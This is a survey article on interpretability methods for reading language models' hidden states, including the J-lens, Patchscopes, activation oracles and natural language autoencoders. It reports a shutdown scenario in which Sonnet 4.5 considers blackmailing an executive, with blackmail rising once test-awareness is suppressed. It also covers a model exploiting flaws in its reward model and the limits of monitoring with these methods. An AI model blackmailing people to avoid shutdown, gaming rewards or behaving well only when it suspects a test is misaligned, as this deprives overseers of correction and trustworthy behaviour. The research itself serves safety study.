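In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 had to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently working out 3² − 2. Gurnee and colleagues read the states at the fragment "ook" in "crookedly". Going up through the layers, the first meaningful words were "arithmetic" and "math". Later layers gave "nine" and then "seven", the result. In the last few layers, the list switched to "edly", the fragment the model was about to write.

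This sequence is typical. In roughly the first third of the model, the lists are mostly noise. From about 38% to 92% of the depth, they tend to contain abstract concepts, and the same concept often stays at the top of the list over several neighboring positions. After that, they contain the words the model is about to output. This last change is partly a result of the method, because the lens turns into the model's own output step as it approaches the last layer. The change therefore can't show that the abstract content has gone. In the probing results described earlier, last-layer states did only slightly worse than middle ones at classifying texts, which suggests that much of that content is still there.

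The noisy first third is harder to explain. The early layers may hold little that the model could put into words, or they may hold such content in a form that an average over so many later layers can't capture. To look for a change at this depth without the lens, the researchers replaced the input embedding of a country's name with a blend of two countries' embeddings, such as 60% of one and 40% of the other. They tested 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the state moved smoothly from one country to the other as the proportions changed. From about 38% depth, it stayed close to one country until the proportions reached some threshold, then switched abruptly to the other.

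So the model begins to settle on one interpretation at about the depth where the lists become readable. The boundary is therefore unlikely to be purely an artifact of the lens, though a better method might still be able to read words from earlier layers. Nanda and two colleagues repeated parts of the study on Qwen 3.6 27B and found similar bands of layers with less distinct borders.

The J-lens also gives a rough measure of coordinate mismatch. At about 38% depth, a token's J-lens vector is almost at a right angle to its logit-lens vector. About 20% further up, their cosine similarity is around 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees, and near the top it approaches 1. The directions that make the model say a word therefore turn gradually toward the unembedding directions over the middle of the model, which explains why the logit lens works in late layers but fails in earlier ones.

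### Swapping one concept for another

To find out whether the model uses what the lists show, Gurnee and colleagues changed it. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears in the middle-layer lists although it's in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers took the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" as the two columns of a matrix V and computed

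c = V⁺h and h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, so c holds the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the state h, and σ exchanges them. If h contains 5 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant", the new state h′ contains 0.2 units of "spider" and 5 of "ant". The rest of h stays the same. Making this swap at all positions in a range of layers changed the model's top answer from 8 to 6.

On 50 such two-step questions, with a replacement chosen at random from the same category, the new answer ranked first in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

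The swap might change the answer directly, without any reasoning about animals, if the vector for "spider" already contains some "8". To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the answer, which fits a model that first identifies the animal and then its number of legs. On Qwen, however, Nanda's group found that swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose vectors are closely related. He accepts the original finding, but the Qwen result means that a successful swap alone doesn't prove a two-step computation.

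A model can also use a single vector for several purposes. When the researchers replaced the vector for "France" with the one for "China" in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent, each answer changed accordingly. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps (40%) succeeded at normal strength and 101 at double strength. Results varied widely by category, with 42 of 48 swaps succeeding for countries and none for number words at normal strength. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), which also applies the lens to models that reuse their layers, repeated this test on a Qwen model and found that 42% of swaps succeeded.

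J-lens vectors are chosen for their effect on output, so we should expect them to affect it. A fairer test starts with a concept's representation found by other means. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the states from prompts that involve a concept and subtracted the average for other concepts. They then split the resulting vector into a part that a few J-lens vectors can reproduce and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance in the naming test below and roughly 10–15% in the test with two-step questions.

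| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: the new item reaches the top five | Two-step question: the new answer comes first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the concept that J-lens vectors reproduce | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept | 5% | 28% |

In the naming test, the model had to think of, say, a sport and then name it. The remainder's 28% on two-step questions fell to 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-lens components at their original values, which kept later layers from restoring the new concept there. Most of the remainder's effect therefore passed through the J-lens directions rather than through a separate route to the answer.

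All these swaps used vectors calculated for the layer where they were inserted. They show that middle and late layers respond to word-like directions in their own coordinates, but they give little evidence of how layer 5 would respond to the "spider" vector from a much later layer.

### Suppressing the word-like content

Gurnee and colleagues also removed this content across a range of layers. At each position, they found the ten most active J-lens vectors and deleted the state's component along each one. They skipped the vectors for any token among the unmodified model's ten most likely next words, because they wanted to disrupt the model's reasoning and not its ability to say a particular word.

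Sonnet 4.5 remained fluent. Even when the suppression covered the widest range of layers, it performed almost as well as before on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU knowledge test, on judging sentiment and grammar, and on finding answers in a given passage. Its accuracy on two-step questions fell from almost perfect to near zero. It did much worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 on summarizing, translating, completing analogies, recalling trivia and writing sonnets. Its math performance fell much less when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer immediately. Written steps seem to partly substitute for these internal representations.

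Even if the model can still do a task after the deletion, the task might depend on word-like content. Nanda expects such a deletion to remove only a fraction of any concept, because J-lens vectors match the model's own directions imperfectly. The procedure also deletes only ten of these vectors, while about 25 are typically active at once.

Gurnee and colleagues compare these results with global workspace theory, a neuroscientific theory of consciousness. It holds that the brain runs many specialized processes in parallel, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), which announced the work, characterizes consciously accessible activity as activity that people can describe, control and use for deliberate reasoning. The J-lens content has similar properties in the model. It determines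 what the model reports, instructions about what to think of partly control it, and many different computations use it. In the middle layers, the next feed-forward sublayer amplifies J-lens vectors roughly ten times as much as random directions.

The researchers make no claim about subjective experience, and they acknowledge that the architecture differs from the brain's. The brain's workspace sends information back through recurrent connections, which a standard transformer lacks within a single pass. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped develop the theory of the human workspace, describe "several points of close similarity" between the model and that workspace in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* Nanda is convinced that the model has a kind of working memory for intermediate results but takes no position on the analogy with consciousness, and the evidence for a working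 memory doesn't depend on that analogy.

### What a list of tokens leaves out

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it has no entry for a concept whose name takes several tokens. "Blackmail" shows up only as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". In a test with 126 prompts, the lens was much worse at finding intermediate concepts with longer names.

Gurnee and colleagues built a partial remedy, the template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote passages that would naturally continue with that word. The researchers averaged the model's states at the end of those passages and computed the direction that best distinguishes them from the states for other words. The lens finds long words about as well as short ones. But because it is built from states in which the model is about to say a word, it sometimes shows the answer too early, as the tuned lens does.

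The vocabulary therefore affects which concepts researchers can discover. Qwen's vocabulary includes many Chinese phrases, including one token that means "what does it mean". Nanda's group found this token and three similar ones in the lists for puns, crossword clues and the first lines of poems, where the kind of text was still unclear. When the researchers pushed the model's states away from these tokens, the model recognized puns and continued rhymes less often. Nanda calls the result preliminary. If it holds up, English-centered models may have the same concept but no single token that would show it in the lists.

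A list of words also doesn't show how the words are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" might mean that the model is counting a spider's legs, or just that the three topics are present. Methods that have a model describe a state in full sentences can express such relations, but are more likely to describe relations that aren't there. Some J-lens lists make no sense even to the method's developers, who can't tell whether the cause is noise, a concept without a short name, or content they fail to recognize.

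The readout leaves out most of a hidden state. The roughly 25 active J-lens vectors together never explained more than 10% of the variance of the states beyond what random vectors would. But vectors that explain little of the variance can still matter to the model's output. Suppose one entry of a state varies between −100 and 100 but no later layer uses it, while another varies between −1 and 1 and fully determines the answer. The second entry accounts for only about 0.01% of the variance. Ostrow and colleagues prove more generally that a direction the J-lens favors can explain any share of the variance.

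Their theory also predicts what the lens will miss. The weight that the averaged Jacobian gives to a direction v is the product of three quantities:

‖Jₗv‖ = a(v) · ρτ(v) · ρc(v)

The first, a, is the average size of the effect that a small push along v has on the final states. The other two run from 0 to 1 and measure how consistent the effect is across later positions (ρτ) and across contexts (ρc). If a push raises a word's score in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, the effects cancel and the lens misses the direction, even if the effect is strong in every context. The lens is therefore likely to miss information whose meaning depends heavily on context. Ostrow and colleagues confirmed the predicted order of directions in two-layer transformers trained on artificial sequences, but they haven't tested it in a large model.

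### Listed content and used content

A concept can appear in a list without affecting how the model performs a task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its states. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the lists about equally often for both tasks, but only naming the author relied on it.

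A model can also use information that does not appear in the lists. To continue a text with lines of a fixed width, the model has to track how many characters each line contains. It broke its lines at about the right place even though no numbers appeared in the lists, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not affect the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model had the information in both cases, but put it into a word-like form only when it had to report it or calculate with it.

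This matters for anyone who wants to use the lens to monitor a model. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Before the model had written anything, the lists included "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed about 30 tokens related to tests and simulations, the share of responses in which the model called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

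Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model behaved well partly because it recognized the test. Nanda is more cautious, because suppressing a word's direction also makes the model less likely to write that word, and not writing "this is a test" may by itself change how the model reasons afterward. He still expects some real effect, and he considers the lens useful for suggesting explanations that other methods can check.

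The researchers don't consider the lens sufficient for monitoring, because a harmful habit that training has made automatic might run without any word-like representation, as character counting did.

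## Having a model describe a hidden state placed in its own prompt

Several methods insert a hidden state into a prompt in place of an ordinary word and have the model describe it. The model can write whole sentences, which show how words relate to one another in a way that a list of tokens can't. If the description is right, it reveals part of what the state contains. It also shows that the layers above the insertion point can process a vector from another prompt, and sometimes from a different layer.

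### How Patchscopes works

The general procedure comes from Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*. It needs a source prompt, which is the text under study, and a target prompt, which the researchers write to draw out a description. They then take four steps:

1. Run the model on the source prompt and copy the hidden state at position i after layer l.
2. If necessary, transform the copy with a map f, such as a matrix fitted to data.
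3. Run a model on the target prompt up to layer l* and replace the state at position i* with the copy.
4. Let that model finish the remaining layers and continue the text.

In symbols, step 3 is

h_target(i*, l*) ← f(h_source(i, l))

In most of the experiments, the same model processes both prompts and f leaves the state unchanged.

Suppose the source prompt mentions the United States. The researchers copy the hidden state of the name's last token, "States", after a middle layer, by which point attention has combined it with "United". They then run the model on the target prompt "The largest city in x", replace the state of "x" with the copy, and let the model continue the text. Nothing else from the source prompt reaches this run, so the model can identify the country only from the copied state. The attempt counts as a success if the next 20 tokens include "New York City".

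GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, correctly answered questions about a country's largest city 68% of the time, averaged over source layers. The researchers counted a success if any target layer produced the answer, so accuracy would be lower with a single fixed target layer.

The logit lens is a special case of this procedure, in which the target layer is the last one and only the output step remains.

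SelfIE, which Chen, Vondrick and Mao released in the same year, also places a hidden state in a prompt and has a model interpret it in words, without training it for the task. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the two methods as closely related and cite the Patchscopes paper for both.

### Which layers can exchange states

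To recover a model's next-token prediction from an earlier layer, Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a target prompt that repeats tokens, such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?". They copied the hidden state from the earlier layer into the same layer of the target prompt, replacing the state of the last token. From layer 10 upward, this method matched the model's actual prediction more often than the logit lens and the tuned lens did in all four models they tested, with gains of up to 98% in layers 18 to 22. Below layer 10, the tuned lens was slightly better.

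The comparison is somewhat biased toward patching. A lens skips the remaining layers, while a patched model runs them, so part of the gain may come from those layers completing a prediction that the state did not yet contain. The experiment also doesn't test whether a state works at a different depth, because the source and target layers were the same.

The questions about attributes, such as a country's largest city, do test this, because the researchers tried every combination of source and target layer. Success was highest when both layers came from the early-to-middle part of the model. These combinations include moving a state from a middle layer down to an early one without a map to translate it. States from late layers worked less often. Ghandeharioun and colleagues attribute this to the shift toward next-token prediction, which would be a mismatch in content.

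A comparison with probes complicates that explanation. On 12 types of question, patching clearly beat a linear probe on six and clearly lost on one. For the name of a company's CEO, for example, patching scored 48% and the probe 5%. The gap is partly because half of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples and the probe had only one attempt at each answer. However, where the probe did win, it was almost always in the late layers. A probe fitted to one layer can adapt to that layer's coordinates, so in those cases the late states probably still held the attribute, but in a form that the patched model couldn't use. The researchers suspect that a more flexible map f would recover more from late layers.

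Late target layers also cause trouble because the original "x" remains in the layers below. If its state is replaced at layer 10, the tokens that follow can still attend to the original in earlier layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues saw this when they had Vicuna 13B, a chat model, describe names. For "Diana, Princess of Wales", the state of "Wales" at layers 1 and 2 produced "Country in the United Kingdom". At layer 5 the model described the title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales, and at layer 6 it described Diana herself. For "Paris Hilton", the description was also right by layer 6, but from layer 7 the model explained that x is a placeholder.

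*Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024), a later walk-through of the method, recommends inserting a state at a lower layer than the one it came from to get longer descriptions. The team inserted states from a 40-layer model at its first layer and found that the model typically identified names from states below layer 20. So even the lowest layers of an ordinary model can make some use of states that many layers have already processed. The same team also patched states within a single prompt to correct wrong answers to two-step questions.

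### States outside the model's usual range

An ordinary model has not been trained on vectors copied from elsewhere. Barez and colleagues warn that inserting one can push the model's internal states outside their normal range, which may distort the description or lose important parts of the original. A mismatch in scale, coordinates or content could cause this.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Anthropic researchers Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) replaced an input embedding with a state from a middle-to-late layer and had a copy of the same model describe it without further training. The copy produced nonsense. Patchscopes probably succeeded more often because its task was easier. Its states came from recognizable names, the model often had to supply only a single fact, and the researchers could choose among many layers.

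Changing the length of the inserted vector is sometimes enough to improve the model's description. In *Superscopes*, Jacobi and Niv (2025) multiplied a vector by a factor α before inserting it. They mainly studied the updates that feed-forward sublayers add to the residual stream, for which Patchscopes almost never produced sensible descriptions. For the last token of "Red Hot Chili Peppers", the update at layer 5 gave "Chemical Compound" at α = 3, "Rock band" at α = 9 and "Band from California" at α = 12. Scaling sometimes improved the descriptions of full hidden states as well. At layer 4, the last token of "Alexander the Great" produced a description of Barack Obama, but when the state's length was tripled, the model described an ancient Greek king.

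The evidence consists mostly of such examples. In a larger comparison, Jacobi and Niv counted far more successes with amplification than without it. But they tried several values of α for each vector when amplifying and made only one attempt without amplification. The extra attempts would produce more successes even if amplification did nothing.

Later updates turn a long vector less than a short one, so an amplified vector can pass through many layers with its direction almost intact. Jacobi and Niv think that amplification strengthens features that are otherwise too weak for the model to detect. But multiplying a vector by 12 strengthens all its features equally, and in a pre-norm model the next sublayer normalizes the vector anyway.

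Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest the same explanation for why they insert a state at roughly the length typical of its original layer, which is much longer than an ordinary embedding. They suspect that the state then passes through the early layers nearly unchanged until it reaches layers that can use it, though they haven't studied this carefully. If they are right, the extra length lets a late state bypass the early layers rather than helping those layers use it.

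### Training a model to read states

Researchers can also train a model to read hidden states instead of using an unmodified one. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced this approach in 2024 as LatentQA. Each training example consists of a hidden state, a question about it and the correct answer. The researchers know the answer because they put the relevant information in the prompt that produces the state. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a prompt tells a model to reply with a brief sense of triumphant hubris. The model being trained receives a state from that prompt and a question about how the assistant will respond, and it learns to answer that the replies will convey self-assured victory. An off-the-shelf language model wrote the prompts, questions and answers.

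In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such readers on a much broader mixture of about a million examples. Around 64,000 came from the LatentQA data, and another 336,000 were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether its sentiment is positive or its claim is true. In the remaining 600,000, the reader received states from web text or chats and had to write the words that came just before or after them. This last task needs no labels, so researchers can generate as much data for it as they like.

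The states came from 25%, 50% and 75% of the original model's depth, and in the open models the reader received them after its second layer:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here v is the state to be read and h is the reader's own state at a placeholder token. The formula scales v to the same length as h, whichever layer v came from, so the inserted vector's size is normal for the reader. Training has to handle any differences in coordinates and content.

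Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether these readers, which they call activation oracles, could uncover information hidden in a model. In one test, 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle received states from a conversation that didn't contain the word, along with the question "What is the secret word in this text?" Other tests involved a hidden instruction, a topic that a model had received extra training on, and facts about invented people.

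| What the oracle had to find | Activation oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Secret word | 21% | 4%, best other method that uses internal states |
| Hidden instruction | 59% | 52%, best other method that uses internal states |
| Topic of extra training (score out of 5) | 2 | 2, method that compares two models' internal states |
| Facts about invented people, open models | about 14% | about 5%, untrained reader |

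A score of 2 in the third test means that an auditing agent roughly identified the topic from the oracle's descriptions. The comparison methods used task-specific procedures, some with several steps, while the oracle needed only a question. But the oracle often gave wrong answers, and it was not trained to express uncertainty.

A good score for a trained reader shows that a model can learn to translate hidden states into words, but not that the original model's lower layers could already process them. On seven new classification tasks, untrained readers performed close to chance, although Karvonen and colleagues suspect that this was due to the prompt format rather than a basic inability. Training a model with 8 billion parameters took only about 10 hours on one graphics processor, which suggests that the model already had much of the necessary ability and mainly learned to apply it to unfamiliar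 vectors.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies problems in this recipe's LatentQA conversations and its task of predicting neighboring text. Its proposed improvements include better conversations, states from several layers and positions at once, and a stronger inserted signal. The stronger signal fits the idea that a longer vector survives the early layers better.

### Natural language autoencoders

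Supervised training requires examples for which someone knows what a state contains. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid most of this requirement by using two models. A verbalizer receives a hidden state in place of an input embedding and writes a description of it. A reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the state. Training minimizes the squared distance between the original state h and the reconstruction ĥ. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

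FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average state. Always guessing the average gives a score of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. They scale all states to length 1 first, so the score reflects only direction.

Because an untrained verbalizer wrote nonsense, the researchers first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which read text snippets and described what a language model would probably be attending to at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the snippets' final states, and the reconstructor learned to produce the states from the summaries. This brought the FVE to about 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the verbalizer for descriptions that led to better reconstructions, raised it to 0.6–0.8. The researchers also tried passing the state through a learned linear map and offset before inserting it, but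 this improved performance only slightly. A separate correction of coordinates seems to add little once training has adapted the reader's weights.

The descriptions also became more informative on five tests with known answers, though some gains were small. For Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy on a classification test rose from 83% to 86%.

The two models could have developed a private code that reconstructs states well but means something else to a human reader. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information must be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

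The method has helped explain real failures. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language.

Reading states this way takes a lot of compute, however, because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each state. The researchers therefore find it impractical to describe the state at every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

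### Reading the state or guessing

A correct description may reveal little about the model's internal reasoning. Suppose the model receives a hidden state computed from a negative film review. It might reconstruct the phrase "two hours I'll never get back" from the state and then judge the sentiment as it would with any text. Researchers call this text inversion. The answer would be correct, but people could get it by reading the review.

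The test with invented people controls for this. In Li and colleagues' original version, readers trained on LatentQA data did not perform significantly better than chance. Karvonen and colleagues' version used 100 people, each with six attributes such as a favorite food. They trained a model on 500 biographies and interviews per person, then gave it only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva". Recovering that sentence wouldn't reveal her favorite food. The oracle also couldn't know the facts from its own training, because it came from the model as it was before this training.

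The open models' 14% on this test is therefore better evidence than a higher score on film reviews would be. The 5% baseline is imperfect, because training may also have taught the oracle to give better-formed guesses. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, but broader training data made no clear difference to its score. The facts may also have been hard to find in the states, since linear probes achieved only 25% on a related dataset.

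The autoencoders' best-known audit lacks one of these safeguards. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. AI agents using the autoencoder could identify this as the cause of the model's behavior without access to the training data. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the same model, so the explanation could have come from the verbalizer's own weights.

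The explanations differed between layers, which is some evidence that they did not come entirely from the verbalizer's weights. Those from an autoencoder trained just below the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while those from one trained two-thirds of the way up mentioned only particular habits that resulted from the training.

The wording of a question can also lead a model to guess. When the researchers turned a verbalizer into an activation oracle and asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, it invented an explanation involving memorable brand names. Rewording questions changed such oracles' scores by up to 10%. An autoencoder receives no specific question that could suggest an answer, but it also makes things up. For a text about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Its statements were more reliable when they described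 a text's general theme rather than specific details, or when they recurred at several neighboring tokens. Deleting true statements from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual statements.

Descriptions of a model's unspoken beliefs can't be checked against a text, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether descriptions suggesting that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested became more or less common when they should. These descriptions appeared in only 4% of ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing tests. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same for all of them, though several differences were within the noise.

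The researchers also tested whether editing a description changed the model's behavior to match. Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description of its state at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the description, passed the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's state. In about half the attempts, the model changed its rhyme as intended, mostly to "mouse" or "house".

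This doesn't prove that the model had planned a rhyme, since the added vector might just make it more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting vector. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, even though the edit didn't name any number. However, the original behavior depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

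## Copying a late-layer state into an earlier layer

Researchers can also copy a hidden state into a lower layer of the same model, rerun the layers above it and check whether the answer improves. This tests reuse more directly than a description does, because the lower layers have to continue the model's computation from a state formed in a higher layer. Most of these experiments use two-step questions, like the earlier one about the animal that spins webs.

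### When the middle entity comes too late

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model needs to know that John Lennon performed the song and that Yoko Ono was his wife. The model first has to find Lennon, the middle entity. Models often fail on such questions even when they answer both steps correctly when asked each one separately.

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the model sometimes identifies the middle entity too late. Each layer has its own weights, so a fact stored in layer 10 is available only there. If "Lennon" appears at layer 20, the layer that could have supplied his wife's name has already run. The river bank example from Mozer and colleagues illustrates the same problem.

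Biran and colleagues traced questions through the layers with Patchscopes, using the models themselves to generate text descriptions of their hidden states. They examined two positions, the end of the first step ("Imagine") and the end of the question ("is"). In LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers, when the answer was correct, the middle entity became readable at the end of the first step around layer 9 on average. Information from there began to reach the end of the question around layer 10, and the answer became readable around layer 13 or 14.

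When the model answered incorrectly, the middle entity appeared only around layer 12, but information began to flow to the question's last position around layer 7. The last position may therefore have drawn on the "Imagine" position before "Lennon" appeared there. But the middle entity appeared later on failed questions in only four of the six models, and slightly earlier in the other two.

### Back-patching

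If the hypothesis is right, moving the late result down to the layers that store the second fact should help. Biran and colleagues call this back-patching:

1. Run the model on the question and record the hidden state at one position after a source layer.
2. Run it on the same question again, and at a lower target layer, replace the state at the same position with the recorded one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish and generate an answer.

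In the example, copying the state of "Imagine" from layer 20 into layer 9 would let layer 10 process "Imagine" again, this time with "Lennon" already in the state. The researchers didn't train the model or translate the state.

They built 82,020 questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and removed those that a model could answer from an incomplete version, such as "The spouse of the performer is". For each model, they selected 202 to 595 questions that it got wrong even though it answered both steps correctly in isolation. The table shows how many of these questions back-patching could correct.

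| Model | Layers | Patched at the end of the first step | Patched at the end of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 63% | 62% |

These percentages are less impressive than they look, because a question counted as corrected if any pair of source and target layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. If each patch had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer, 39% of the questions would count as corrected by luck alone. Real attempts aren't independent, and a model rarely produces a particular name by accident. But Patchscopes could already decode the right answer at the end of the question in 33% to 65% of the failed cases, so a small disturbance might sometimes have been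 enough to make the model produce it.

A good control would insert states from unrelated questions, or random vectors of the same length, and count successes in the same way. Biran and colleagues report no such baseline. They report that back-patching kept 100% of the originally correct answers, but this too requires only one pair of layers per question that leaves the answer correct.

Luck probably doesn't explain all the successes. LLaMA 2 13B has more layer pairs to try than the 7B model but a lower success rate. Its successful pairs also form a pattern. Patches at the end of the first step worked best from lower source layers, where the model identifies the middle entity, while patches at the end of the question worked best from upper source layers into low target layers. Random disturbances might also have a larger effect when many layers remain to process them, but there's no obvious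 reason why they would work best from different source layers at the two positions.

Patchscopes had already tried something similar with Vicuna 13B. It generated 1,104 two-step questions and kept only the 46 for which the model answered both steps correctly on their own. For "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script", it processed the description of the company separately, then copied the description's final state into the position of "of" in "The current CEO of", where it stood in for the company's name.

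This raised accuracy from 20% (9 questions) to 50% (23 questions). Prompting the model to think step by step reached only 36%, but that comparison is unfair because the model could write only 20 tokens, too few for much reasoning. Here, too, a question counted as correct if any combination of layers worked. Most successes came from target layers 6 to 16 of 40, and patching downward worked better on average than patching upward. The researchers suggest that higher targets fail because the model has already processed "CEO of" by then and passed the result on.

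### One fixed pair of layers

Choosing the best pair of layers for every question requires knowing the answer, so back-patching isn't yet a practical way to improve a model. In *Auto-Patching*, Jan, Tahory and colleagues (2025) instead always copied from layer 15 to layer 8 of LLaMA 2 7B, and trained a small classifier to choose the positions. To get training data, they patched one position at a time and recorded whether the model then answered correctly.

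On 1,024 two-step questions from the MuSiQue dataset, accuracy rose from 18.5% to 23.6%, compared with 27.4% when the model thought step by step. The net gain equals about 6% of the questions the model originally got wrong. In a separate test, back-patching corrected over 40% of the questions the same model had got wrong. The tests aren't directly comparable, because Jan and colleagues included questions whose separate facts the model may not have known, but back-patching's freedom to pick layers for each question probably explains much of the gap.

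In practice, the classifier patched all but one or two positions in each question, usually leaving out the start-of-text marker, periods or unknown symbols. Replacing layer 8's states with layer 15's at nearly every position amounts to running layers 9 to 15 twice. The experiment is therefore better evidence about repeating a block of layers than about finding the one state that was computed too late.

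### Letting a lower layer choose what to retrieve

*Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) gives a somewhat different account of why two-step questions fail. It studies prompts such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", whose correct answer is Leopold. Llama 2 7B preferred the correct answer for 52% of 568 questions about people, and the middle entity (Maria in the Mozart example) for 42%.

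When the model failed, its last position drew heavily on the state of "mother" around layer 28. That state activates the knowledge that Maria's husband was Leopold, but only in the few remaining layers, and it raises the score of "Maria" even more than that of "Leopold". Yu and colleagues therefore agree only partly with the earlier hypothesis. They conclude that the second step takes place, but that its result scores lower than the middle entity.

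Their remedy is an extra attention module for one lower layer. It works like ordinary attention, except that it retrieves information from higher layers:

B = softmax(h_low W_Q (h_high W_K)ᵀ / √d′) · h_high W_V W_O

Here h_low contains the states entering the lower layer, h_high contains the states from that layer up to the top, and d′ is the size of the module's vectors. After a normal first pass, the model adds B to the lower layer's input and runs again. Training adjusts only the module's four matrices W.

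The researchers first tested the module at each layer of Llama 7B on sums of three numbers. Placing it at layer 6 raised accuracy from 67% to 93%. Accuracy fluctuated widely with the module at layers 0 to 5 and declined steadily as it moved above layer 6. They then added a module at layer 6 to four newer models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average over five arithmetic and reasoning datasets rose from 47% to 77%, and accuracy on two-step factual questions rose from 9% to 43%.

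Much of this gain may come from training on the tasks, since the baseline model had no such training. A fairer comparison would train an equally large module that receives no input from higher layers. The sweep over layers is a partial control, because modules of the same size produced smaller gains when placed higher in the model.

For the Mozart question, the module brought the state of "mother" from layers 27 to 30 into the last position at layer 6, as its designers intended. This shows that layer 6 can use information from near the top of the model, though not necessarily in its original form, because W_V and W_O can translate the state into other coordinates on the way.

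### Which part of the late state helps

Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Write Back the Δ*, separate what a late state adds from what it shares with the earlier one. They start from Recirculation, an earlier 2026 method by Mozer and four co-authors, which mixes a late state into an early one in a frozen model:

z̃_d = β z_d + α (‖z_d‖ / ‖z_s‖) z_s

For a given token, z_d is the state at the shallow target layer and z_s is the state at the deeper source layer. The fraction rescales z_s to the length of z_d. In the main comparison, the strength α is between 0.15 and 0.25 and β is 0.9 or 1, so most of the original z_d remains.

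Ye and colleagues define the increment, Δ = z_s − z_d, as what the layers between the target layer and the late layer have added. They compared writing back the full late state, the increment alone, and the target layer's own state. Within each model, they kept the layers, strength and rescaling the same. The table shows perplexity on web text, where lower is better.

| Model | Source → target | No write-back | Full late state | Increment Δ | Target's own state |
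|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 11 → 4 | 30.8 | 29.7 | 29.2 | 31.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 → 9 | 23.7 | 22.8 | 21.9 | 23.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35 → 16 | 43.0 | 41.5 | 40.2 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 26 → 13 | 25.6 | 24.6 | 24.0 | 25.6 |

Writing back the target's own state changes at most its length and brought no improvement, so the benefit of the full state must come from the increment.

Why the increment works better alone is less clear, because a write-back of the full state already contains it. If we write a for α times the rescaling factor, then

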